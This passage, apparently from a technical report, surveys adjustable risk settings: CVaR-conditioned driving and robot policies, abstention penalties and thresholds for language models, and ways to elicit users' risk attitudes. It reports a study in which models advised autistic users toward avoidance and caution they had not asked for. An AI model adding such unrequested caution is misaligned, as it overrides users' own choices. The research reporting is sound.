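| Standard method (DDPG), no risk setting | 1–5% | 95–99% |

The 2% setting had a very low crash rate because the car hardly ever merged. Caution interfered much less with the left turn. At 2% and 10%, the car always completed the turn without crashing, while C51, a method that learns the distribution but ignores risk, crashed in 4–14% of trials.

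The car also performed poorly at 100%, the boldest level. In the traffic it had trained on, it crashed on 15% of left turns, while a car trained with the standard method never crashed, although both had the same number of training updates and should have had roughly the same objective. The percentages also don't accurately describe what the system computes. At 2%, the formula printed in the paper subtracts about 0.8 standard deviations from the average return, whereas the true CVaR of a normal distribution would subtract 2.4, so it would be wrong to tell a passenger that the car considers "the worst 2% of cases".

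A later system for mobile robots did better. In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) compared policies (rules for choosing actions) whose caution level could be adjusted with policies trained for a single level. They tested every policy on 500 episodes in 50 unfamiliar layouts. With a narrow field of view, the adjustable policies averaged 0.64 collisions per episode and the single-level ones 0.91. With sparse sensors, the figures were 0.26 and 0.68. The best version reused each recorded experience with a newly drawn caution level, so the robot could learn about many levels from one movement. With the narrow field of view, a version that kept the original level had no fewer collisions than the single-level policies.

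With sparse sensors, collisions rose steadily from 0.19 per episode at the 25% level to 0.55 at 100%. But with the narrow view, the 25% level had slightly more collisions than the 50% level and earned less reward. The difference in collisions is small enough to be due to chance, but these results give no reason to choose the 25% level over the 50% level with that view. The researchers also ran a real robot through an office, but two runs per setting are too few to compare levels.

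### What adjustability costs in training

Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, object that training across many levels of caution requires far more observations. They could not test this against Choi and colleagues' system because its code was not public, and Choi and colleagues gave every method the same amount of training. The 15% crash rate at Tang and colleagues' least cautious setting is better evidence of a drawback, because it appeared with equal training.

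The system also gets little training at extreme levels. Tang and colleagues drew levels evenly between 1% and 100% over 5,000 episodes, so only about 50 episodes used a level of 2% or less. A developer can train for longer, or draw extreme levels more often and middle levels less often. If users will choose from only two or three levels, training a separate policy for each may be simpler.

### When a plan changes midway

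With CVaR, a plan for a sequence of decisions can also look best at the start but wrong partway through, even if nothing unexpected has happened. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with a CVaR level of 10%. An agent makes a move that earns 2 points with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice. At that choice, it can take a safe option worth 0 points or a gamble that earns 1 point with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1.

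When the agent plans at the start, the worst 10% of cases are exactly those in which it reaches the second choice. Over those cases, the gamble averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 and the safe option averages 0, so the agent plans to gamble. When it reaches the second choice and recalculates, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes is the loss of 2, so it abandons its plan and takes the safe option. The systems built by Tang and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues can both have this problem because they recalculate CVaR at the same level in each new situation.

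Gagne and Dayan compare three ways of handling the level, using a simulated grid. Leaving on the right earns 3 points, leaving on the left loses 2, and falling into lava at the bottom loses 15. Moves to the right are twice as likely to slip downward. At a level of 18%, the agents behaved as follows:

| Method | Behavior | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate at the same level at every step | Heads right, but turns back after slipping | It abandons its own plans |
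| Commit to the risk judgment made at the start, adjusting the level along the way | Heads right everywhere, even beside the lava | It can act boldly after bad luck |
| Apply CVaR to later CVaRs, step by step | Heads left from the start | It can be far more cautious than its level suggests |

In the example with the gamble, the second method raises the level from 10% to 100% when the system reaches the second choice, because all the cases that get there are already among the worst 10%. The third method can be extremely cautious. In another version of the example, it accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 points to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5.

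If a passenger chooses a level for a whole trip, committing at the start comes closest to what she asked for, but it is harder to build. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, examine a popular approach in which the policy's only inputs are the situation and the adjusted level. In their example, agents that start at 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same situation with an adjusted level of 50%, yet each needs a different action. No single policy of this kind can be right for all three, so Godbout and Durand advise training separate policies for particular risk profiles. Also giving the network the original level would separate the three cases in this example. The third method is simpler in this respect because its best action never depends on the history (*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2023).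 Research on financial hedging still compares the two approaches. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) explains that committing at the start is equivalent to using a CVaR level that varies over time, but that the right sequence of levels is hard to derive.

A developer can also avoid the problem by using *entropic risk* instead of CVaR. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) cites a proof that, within a broad class of risk measures, only entropic risk gives the same answer when calculated in stages as when calculated all at once. Apart from its sign, entropic risk is the certain equivalent under exponential utility from the first section. Entropic risk doesn't make the system abandon its plans, but its coefficient is harder to explain to users than "the worst 20% of trips."

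### Letting the system set the level

Schubert and colleagues argue that the right level of caution is hard for users to find and changes with the environment. They tested fixed levels in a grid with lava and wind. In two wind directions that the agent had not trained on, the best level was 10% in the first and 90% in the second. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because failure rates in the first direction ranged from 22% to 33% across the levels, and with 100 episodes per level, chance alone could produce a range that wide.

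The Automatic Risk Adaptation system sets its own level based on how unfamiliar a situation is. One network learns to copy the outputs of a second network whose random settings never change. The copying error is small in situations the first network has seen often and large in new ones. The level is e^(−u), where u is the error scaled by its usual size, so u = 0 gives a level of 100% and u = 1 gives 37%. On a difficult simulated walking task, the system eventually failed about a seventh as often as systems with fixed levels, although two of the fixed levels earned more reward on average. In a different task, some runs became so cautious that they explored too little to learn well.

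Zhang and colleagues criticize both fixed levels of caution, which adapt poorly because danger varies from place to place, and automatic rules, which depend on signals that may be incomplete. For instance, a boat that becomes more cautious near obstacles may not detect a dangerous current. During training, their system tries random quantile weights at individual decisions, and this variation fades as training continues. In use, it scores each action using the least favorable weights within a set distance, ρ, of equal weights, then picks the action with the best score.

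They tested it on a simulated boat among hidden whirlpools, using three sets of 50 layouts at each difficulty. These are the success rates on the hardest one:

| Rule for the level in use | Earlier training method | New training method |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 25% | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| Fixed at 50% | 43.3% | 82.7% |
| Fixed at 75% | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| Fixed at 100% | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| Lower level near obstacles | 74.0% | 80.0% |
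| Least favorable weights | Not tested | 86.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the new training. The new rule did four percentage points better than the best fixed level, a difference of six of the 150 layouts. For a simulated indoor drone, it did only 0.3 points better.

The new rule also has a fixed risk setting, ρ, which the researchers chose in advance on separate test layouts. For the boat, ρ was 0.005. Applied to route B, this would raise the 30-minute delay's weight from 10% to about 13%, which is as cautious as CVaR at about 76%. For the drone, ρ was 0.0001, which would raise the weight only to about 10.4%. The results therefore support varied training and mild caution more than constant adaptation.

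The most dangerous fixed setting was the most cautious one, 25%, at which the boat with the new training crashed or left the permitted area in about 91% of runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the information lost when the system ignores the best three-quarters of outcomes. The problem Tang and colleagues described may also contribute, since the boat's predictions assumed it would later act much less cautiously.

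When a system adjusts its own level of caution, the developer's formula becomes the risk setting. Users need to know that formula because they can no longer predict the system's behavior from a list of available levels. The formula's exact form matters. When Schubert and colleagues replaced e^(−u) with 1 − u, a simulated four-legged robot hardly improved after the first 200,000 steps in changing conditions. Many systems also lack practice with a level that changes during a trip, whether the system or a user changes it, because their training keeps one level for each episode.

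Automatic adjustment can also treat a change in the facts as a change in attitude to risk. Suppose a user has chosen the 80% level, and the estimated chance of a delay on route B was 10% but is now equally likely to be 10% or 20%. The robot should then use 15%. This raises the average over the worst 80% of trips from 9 minutes to 10.5, so the robot switches to route A without any change to the user's setting. Lowering the level is a useful substitute for this correction when a system's predictions are too confident in unfamiliar places.

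One compromise is to treat the user's level as a maximum and let the system reduce it. With Schubert and colleagues' formula, a level of 80% set by the user would fall to about 29% when u is 1. The developer must first check that lower levels are safer, because they were not for the boat.

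## Telling a language model how costly mistakes are

The robots in the previous section received their level of caution as a number, which they had learned to use in training. A company can also write a risk setting into a language model's prompt, which costs almost nothing and needs no retraining, but the model may never have learned to act on it. Some large models respond partly to a stated penalty for mistakes, and others hardly at all. Small changes in wording often matter more than the size of the penalty.

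### The penalty rule

The simplest case is a question with one right answer, which the model can either answer or decline because it is too unsure. Declining is called *abstention*. Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses L points. L is the *error penalty*. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × L.

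This is at least zero when

p ≥ L / (1 + L).

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing can never lower the model's score. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is at least 50% confident. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, a penalty of 9 to 90%, and a penalty of 100 to 99%.

This is the threshold formula from the first section, with answering as the action. A wrong answer is a false positive, which loses L points, and withholding a right answer is a false negative, which gives up the one point the answer would have earned.

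The right penalty depends on what happens after the model abstains. Suppose a clinic's phone assistant can answer a caller or pass the call to a nurse. The clinic values a right answer at 10, a wrong answer at −8 and passing the call on at 4. A right answer is 6 better than abstaining and a wrong one is 12 worse, so the penalty L is 12/6 = 2 and the confidence threshold is 67%. At night there is no nurse, and abstaining is worth only 1. A right answer is then 9 better and a wrong one 9 worse, so L is 1 and the threshold falls to 50%.

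The penalty is also the same for all wrong answers. A model that wrongly advises against a biopsy loses the same L points as one that wrongly advises a biopsy, so a medical tool still needs a cost ratio for those two mistakes.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so they reward guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. o4-mini is slightly better by the usual measure, but a penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51.

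Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the scoring system in the question, an approach they call an *open rubric*. Their prompts give partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 75%, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3.

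Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to test questions, such as "Answer only if you are more than 75% confident." They mainly want to improve tests, so that developers stop rewarding guesses. The instruction could also serve as an adjustable risk setting, because a hospital could quickly change 75% to 90%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so the company that deploys the model would have to add one.

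They tried open rubrics on four leading models from 2025, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. These are the average scores per question with a penalty of 1:

| Model | Penalty not mentioned | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

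For the consistency check, the model answers twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree. Stating the scoring rule helped all four models, and they abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still abstained too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten them.

### Changing only the number

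A model might abstain more under a stated penalty just because the prompt mentions abstention. To find out whether the size of the penalty matters, researchers have to change only that number.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RiskEval, a test that tells models the penalty for a wrong answer. The questions came from school math, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100, so the confidence needed to justify answering should have risen from 9% to 99%. The abstention rate barely changed, and the models kept answering nearly every question. Also telling them to base the decision on their own confidence made almost no difference.

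In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found much the same in 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on math, medical and science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of questions wrong, even with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a 100-point penalty, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong loses about 9 points per question.

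Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the number from the effect of the wording. The main test used 12 versions of four small open models on 500 trivia questions. Some prompts stated only Kalai and colleagues' rule. Others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The average abstention rates were:

| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
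|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that named abstention as a possible reply raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it. Other changes in wording also had large effects. Two paraphrases of the 75% rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and telling the models to say "I don't know" if they did not know, with no threshold, produced 55%.

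With the extra line, abstention had little room to rise above 93%. A model that correctly followed the rule but estimated its chance of being right at under 50% on nearly every question would show the same pattern. However, four other models abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

The models were also inconsistent on individual questions. Without the line, on an average of 13.5% of questions, they declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a higher one. One model version did this on 40% of questions. A model that follows the rule could do this only if its estimate of how likely it was to be right changed with the threshold.

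Moon then made the task easier by telling the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 model versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. Yet when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three percentage points.

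### Partial compliance

The best evidence that a model can use a stated threshold comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). The researchers first gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answers. They then told it to answer only if it was more than T% confident, varying T from 0 to 100. The model abstained more often as T rose, and the threshold and its confidence had about equal influence on whether it answered.

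But GPT-4o did not apply the threshold it was given. The group's fitted equation implies that it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

T ≈ 1.8 × confidence − 98.

At 80% confidence, this gives a T of about 46. The model therefore abstained more often than not when told to use a 60% threshold, even when it was 80% confident. By the same equation, telling the model to use a 50% threshold produces an actual threshold of about 82%, and telling it to use 75% produces one of about 96%. The switch is gradual, so near these points the model sometimes answers and sometimes abstains.

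A company could in principle correct for this by asking for a lower threshold than it wants. It would need a separate correction for each model, because the slope was 1.8 for GPT-4o, about 1.05 for a DeepSeek model and 0.66 for Google's Gemma 3. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had to try 20 rewordings and choose the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.

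The commercial models in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Moon's experiments are recent but cover only open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In three families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when told its probability of being right. Newer models may follow stated penalties better. A buyer can do a first check by asking a model the same few hundred questions at two very different penalties, changing nothing else in the prompt.

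### Describing preferences in words

Patients don't usually express their preferences as penalties. In the study described earlier, Basu also tested whether medical advice changes when a patient states a preference in ordinary words, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life. The four models advised on the same cancer and heart cases, with one of 12 such statements added each time, and again rated their own advice on the five-point scale.

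The models acknowledged the patient's values in every trial that stated them, but their ratings moved little. The average shift ranged from 0.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1. The largest possible shift is 4 points, so these are 13% and 27% of the maximum, which matches the paper's sensitivity index of 0.13 to 0.27. The paper also gives the shifts as "3% to 7%" of the maximum, but this is probably an error, since dividing the index by 4 a second time produces those figures.

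We can't tell whether these shifts are too small, because nobody established how far the advice should have moved. Some statements, such as a wish for more say in the decision, don't imply more or less aggressive treatment. Statements about autonomy moved the ratings by about 0.4 points, and statements about risk tolerance moved them by about 1.2.

The direction of the shift is easier to judge, because Basu specified in advance which way the advice should move for eight of the statements. DeepSeek-R1 moved that way every time, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 75% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro 62.5% of the time. With two cases, one run per condition and self-reported scores, the study can't reliably rank the models, but it gives doctors a reason not to treat a model's statement that it considered the patient's wishes as evidence that the advice changed.

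Basu also tested six prompt changes on GPT-5.2. The best two raised the share of shifts in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, or from four statements out of eight to five, which was not a statistically significant improvement. One of these two made the model score each option in a decision matrix. Asking the model to list the patient's values first slightly reduced its response to them.

Prompts had a clearer effect on models' attitudes to financial risk. In the lottery research described earlier, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind RiskEval) also tried cautious and aggressive prompts on their 13-question risk test. One Llama model scored 26 with a neutral prompt, 42 with an aggressive one and 15 with a cautious one. But when the researchers used examples in the prompt to teach models an exact utility function, the models' choices came no closer to it, even with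 40 examples. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* similarly found that models made reasonable decisions for a person described to them in simple situations but did worse in complex ones. A prompt can therefore make a model more or less cautious, but it is a poor way to set a precise level of caution.

### Applying the rule outside the model

If a model doesn't apply the threshold reliably, a few lines of ordinary code can do it instead:

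1. The model gives its best answer, with an instruction never to abstain.
2. A second prompt asks whether that answer is correct, and the program reads the probability the model assigns to "true". If the vendor hides these probabilities, the program can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.
3. The program recalibrates this figure using questions with known answers.
4. It shows the answer if the corrected probability is at least L / (1 + L), and otherwise prints "I don't know".

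Users can change L at any time, and the change affects only the last step. This is the post-processing design from the section on keeping predictions separate.

Wang and colleagues tested a version without recalibration, using the models' stated confidence. The results below are for Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and always abstaining would score 0.

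| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the external rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule raised the scores of all ten models tested on this benchmark, but every score was still below zero. With these penalties, the rule allows a model to answer only when its confidence is at least 91%. GPT-5-nano's confidence averaged 51%, so the rule probably made it decline nearly every question, which would explain a score so close to zero. Its improvement therefore doesn't show that the rule can identify the questions the model gets right. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of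 about 82 percentage points, so the rule still allowed many wrong answers.

Moon did recalibrate, and compared the external rule with the prompt that names abstention. The table gives averages for the 12 small models. The scores are points per 100 questions, converted to the penalty for each threshold:

| Threshold | Penalty | Answered with the prompt | Answered with the external rule | Score with the prompt | Score with the external rule |
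|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 7% | 46% | 5 | 18 |
| 75% | 3 | 9% | 17% | 3 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 8% | 4% | −5 | 1 |

The external rule answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should. Its advantage was clear at a threshold of 50%, but at 75% the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

For these results, Moon recalibrated the rule on questions from the same collection it was tested on. The rule did not transfer reliably to another collection. When Moon recalibrated it on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, it allowed too many answers and did worse than always abstaining at the 75% threshold. Recalibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it allowed too few answers but still did better than the prompt at the 50% threshold. A hospital should therefore recalibrate on the kinds of questions its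 own staff ask, though it may not need many. For one model at the 75% threshold, the rule did worse than always abstaining after recalibration with 100 questions but better with 200, and using all 2,540 improved it only a little more.

### Training with a penalty

Developers can also include the penalty in training. Reasoning models often learn from problems with checkable answers, earning a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Mohamadi and colleagues changed this reward to +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer, a method they call *Reinforced Hesitation*. They trained a separate copy of a small model for each penalty and tested the copies on difficult competition math. The first three columns of figures are per 100 problems, and the last two show what each copy would score at two different penalties:

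| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | About 0 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | About 6 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 eliminated nearly half the errors and lost only one right answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty to 10 avoided another 3.5 errors but lost about 25 more right answers, or roughly seven for each error avoided. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is very harmful. The penalty also can't be set arbitrarily high in training. In an experiment with logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 always abstained.

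Ideally, an adjustable tool would use one model that responds to any penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the penalty at random and stating it in the prompt, much as the robots in the previous section learned from varying levels of caution. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separate copies. A model trained only on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better overall.

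Moon had similar trouble teaching a 7-billion-parameter model to follow thresholds from examples. After training on thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds mostly fixed the order. But adding an unrelated instruction, "Keep your reply to a few words", to the prompt made that version answer 93% of questions at a 75% threshold, compared with 5% without it.

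Separate copies are more dependable and can still provide a simple control. Mohamadi and colleagues describe a *cascade*, in which the most cautious copy tries the question first. If it abstains, the next most cautious one tries, and so on. On the math problems, the full cascade got 90% right and 10% wrong, using an average of 1.6 attempts. Stopping before the copy trained without a penalty gave 88.5% right, 6.9% wrong and 4.6% declined. A user could therefore choose how far down the cascade to go, although the developer has to train and maintain every copy.

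### Fine-tuning and steering

An error penalty determines when a model should answer, but not how it should choose between a safe and a risky investment. For that, developers can use the fine-tuning on pairs of lotteries described earlier, which changed attitudes to health and safety much less than attitudes to money. Wang and colleagues found that the effects of this fine-tuning also carried over to choices among four lotteries, where the models matched the target utility function 71–94% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Each utility function needed its own fine-tuned version of the model, so this method also suits a short menu of settings better than a slider.

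*Steering* changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the activity of Gemma 3 on 25 questions that it answered confidently and 25 that it answered with less confidence. They averaged the activity for each set and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that represents confidence. They then added or subtracted a small amount of this direction while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest push toward high confidence.

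Steering has a large effect and needs no retraining, both useful in a slider, but about two-thirds of the effect came from changing the model's confidence in its answers. Only about a quarter came from changing how it turned confidence into a decision. A risk setting should leave confidence alone and move the threshold for answering. Steering was also poor at selecting which questions to answer. The model answered 33.5% of questions at the cautious end and got 59% of those right, compared with 93% answered and 54% right at the bold end. These figures imply that about half of the additional answers were right, so the questions it had declined were not much harder for it than the ones it had answered. The experiment used one model and aimed to learn whether confidence drives abstention, not to build a control for users.

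### Choosing a method

| Method | How a user changes the setting | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty or preference in the prompt | Edits the text | Making a model roughly more or less cautious | The model may ignore the number, and wording can matter more |
| External rule | Changes L | Questions with answers that staff can check | It needs recalibration on similar questions |
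| Training with a penalty | Chooses among trained copies | High penalties and a stable task | One model that takes any penalty responds only weakly |
| Fine-tuning on risk preferences | Chooses among trained versions | Financial choices | The effect on other areas of life is small |
| Steering | Changes the strength of the push | Research on open models | It distorts the model's confidence |

For most buyers, the external rule is the best place to start, because it works with a model they can't retrain and makes the setting a visible number. But it isn't always the most accurate method. When errors on the math problems carried a penalty, the copies trained for particular penalties did better than a model trained to state its confidence and combined with a threshold. An organization with one stable, high penalty and the means to train a model should compare both methods.

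Much medical advice has no single right answer to check, so a hospital can't apply the penalty rule to it directly. The hospital can still keep the judgment about acceptable risk outside the model by asking for the probability of each important outcome instead of a recommendation. A separate program can then compare those probabilities with the patient's own thresholds. The hospital has to check the probabilities against its own records, but it no longer depends on how the model interprets "much worse" in a prompt.

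## Learning the user's risk attitude and designing the control

Few patients could tell a program what probability threshold to use for them, since most have never had to weigh a missed cancer against a false alarm. The designer therefore has to find out how users would weigh these errors, then give them a control for checking and changing the threshold.

### Lottery choices

Economists often measure risk attitude with a *multiple price list*, a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. In Holt and Laury's version, the safer one pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. On the first line, both have a 10% chance of the higher amount. That chance rises by 10 percentage points on each later line, which makes the riskier lottery more attractive. Someone who cares only about the average payoff switches to it on the fifth line, and a risk-averse person switches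 later.

Clatterbuck and colleagues show how a travel assistant could adapt this method. One itinerary has a long layover, with a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16. Another has a short layover, with a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveler who prefers the first is risk averse about travel time. The assistant would vary the figures until the traveler's preference switched.

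However, they advise against relying on hypothetical choices like these. When Holt and Laury paid people their winnings, the participants avoided risk more than they did in imaginary choices. Higher stakes also made them more cautious, but only when the money was real. The results also depend on the method used. For instance, people seem more risk averse when they sell a lottery than when they buy one. A later review by Holt and Laury found that even the ranking of people from most to least risk averse changed with the method, so a designer can't correct for the differences by adjusting everyone's result by the same amount.

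A risk-aversion coefficient estimated from small lotteries can also imply absurd choices at higher stakes. Under exponential utility, someone who prefers the safer lottery through line six has a coefficient of at least about 0.3 per dollar, which implies that she would refuse an even chance of losing $3 or winning a million dollars. A tool that used this number to manage her retirement savings would be far too cautious.

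### Self-reports and past behavior

A simpler question seems to work better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked a representative sample of 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's general willingness to take risks. Facts such as smoking, traffic offenses and choice of occupation were also informative and helped to predict choices in experiments with real payoffs.

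The survey also asked separately about careers, leisure, driving, health and money. The correlation between answers in different areas was about 0.5, so answers about money account for only about a quarter of the variation in answers about health. A medical tool should therefore ask about medical decisions.

Past behavior is the best evidence when it involves the same kind of decision. A trading app records what an investor bought and what else was available that day, whereas people asked to recall their own choices tend to remember the surprising or unpleasant ones and to present themselves favorably. But a record of choices can also mislead, because an investor who bought the first fund on the list has not necessarily rejected the riskier ones below it. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest combining the record with short questions, such as how satisfied the user was with a particular trade.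 This method is of little use in cancer screening, where most patients have not made similar decisions before.

A tool can also guess someone's risk attitude from a group they belong to. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested how language models advise users who say they are autistic. They asked six models released in 2024 and 2025 about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join coworkers for drinks after a tiring day, and collected 345,000 answers. When the user mentioned autism, the models more often advised avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romantic relationships, although the user had not asked for caution.

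The researchers also interviewed 11 autistic people, who disagreed about this advice. One appreciated not being "pushed into something that would lead to burnout." Another was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out. Members of the same group want different things, so a tool should ask for a user's risk attitude instead of inferring it from a label.

### A few preset classes

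Since the most reliable data are also fairly coarse, Clatterbuck and colleagues predict that matching users to a few preset classes may work better than trying to learn each person's exact attitude. They propose starting with the 0-to-10 question and giving each class a typical behavior in each area of life. For international flights, the classes might be:

| Answer | When to arrive at the airport |
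|---|---|
| 0–1 | 6 hours before the flight |
| 2–3 | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | 1 hour |

The assistant can then adjust to feedback in one area without applying what it learns to another. For example, someone who starts arriving later for flights would not get riskier investments as a result. Clatterbuck and colleagues have not tested this scheme, and they note that some users might be happier with a class that doesn't match their attitude.

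The scheme also requires everyone to agree on which option is risky. Arriving at the airport an hour before a flight is clearly risky, but patients can disagree about whether surgery or waiting is the cautious choice (see the second section). A medical tool therefore can't use a rating of 2 out of 10 to determine which mistake a patient considers worse.

### Questionnaires in finance

Finance has used risk questionnaires the longest. Human advisers developed them, and they were adopted by robo-advisers, which are online services that invest clients' money automatically. A typical questionnaire asks about the client's age, income, plans for the money and likely reaction to a loss. The service converts the answers into a score and uses it to choose one of several portfolios.

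If a questionnaire combines a user's ability to recover from a loss and willingness to risk one into a single score, it can hide which of the two is low. A 30-year-old who would panic and sell after a small loss could get the same score as a 64-year-old who enjoys risk but needs the money next year, and a high-risk portfolio would suit neither of them. Scoring ability and willingness separately, then using the lower score, avoids this problem.

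Birch and colleagues want to adapt these questionnaires for cancer screening. Theirs would cover false positives, false negatives, overtreatment and the value of extra years of life at different levels of quality. In one of their sample statements, the patient would rather risk surgical complications to treat a benign tumor than risk missing a cancer. Nearly everyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than needless surgery would agree, so agreement implies only that the cost ratio is above 1 and the threshold is below 50%. It doesn't distinguish a patient who wants a 2% threshold from one who wants 5%. To set a threshold, the questionnaire has to measure how much worse the patient considers a missed cancer.

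### Asking about false alarms

One way is to ask: "How many people recalled without need would you accept for one more cancer found?" Suppose a woman answers 19. She is willing to recall 20 people of whom one has cancer, so her threshold is 1 in 20, or 5%. An answer of n gives a threshold of 1 / (n + 1), because the answer is her cost ratio. For a woman with a 3% risk of cancer, the advice would be:

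| Answer | Threshold | Advice at a 3% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | No recall |
| 19 | 5% | No recall |
| 49 | 2% | Recall |
| 99 | 1% | Recall |

Most people will give a round number, which does little harm. An answer of 20 gives a threshold of 4.8%, and 50 gives 2.0%.

The question needs the word "more" because it is about the next people in line for recall, not the average person recalled. In the Dutch study from the first section, about a quarter of the readings that led to a recall recommendation involved cancer, or about three false alarms per cancer. But the last five women recalled per 1,000 had about a 5.4% risk of cancer, or roughly 18 false alarms per cancer. If a hospital told a patient about the average and she found it acceptable, software that recorded her answer as 3 would set her threshold at 25%, which she might never have wanted.

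Patients also need to know what a recall involves and what they gain from finding a cancer earlier. Birch and colleagues note that many have never heard of overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused harm. If one in five of the extra cancers found were overdiagnosed, a woman who would accept 20 false alarms to find a harmful cancer should accept at most 16 for each extra cancer found, and fewer if she counts the harm of unnecessary treatment. Her threshold would rise from 4.8% to at least 5.9%.

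### Framing, changes of mind and overrides

Answers also depend on how a question presents the options, which psychologists call a *framing effect*. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that measured risk attitudes change with the size of the payoffs and with whether the question describes outcomes as gains or losses. The order and range of the listed options can also influence answers. A patient answering the recall question may pick a lower number from a menu of 5, 10 and 20 than from a menu of 20, 50 and 100.

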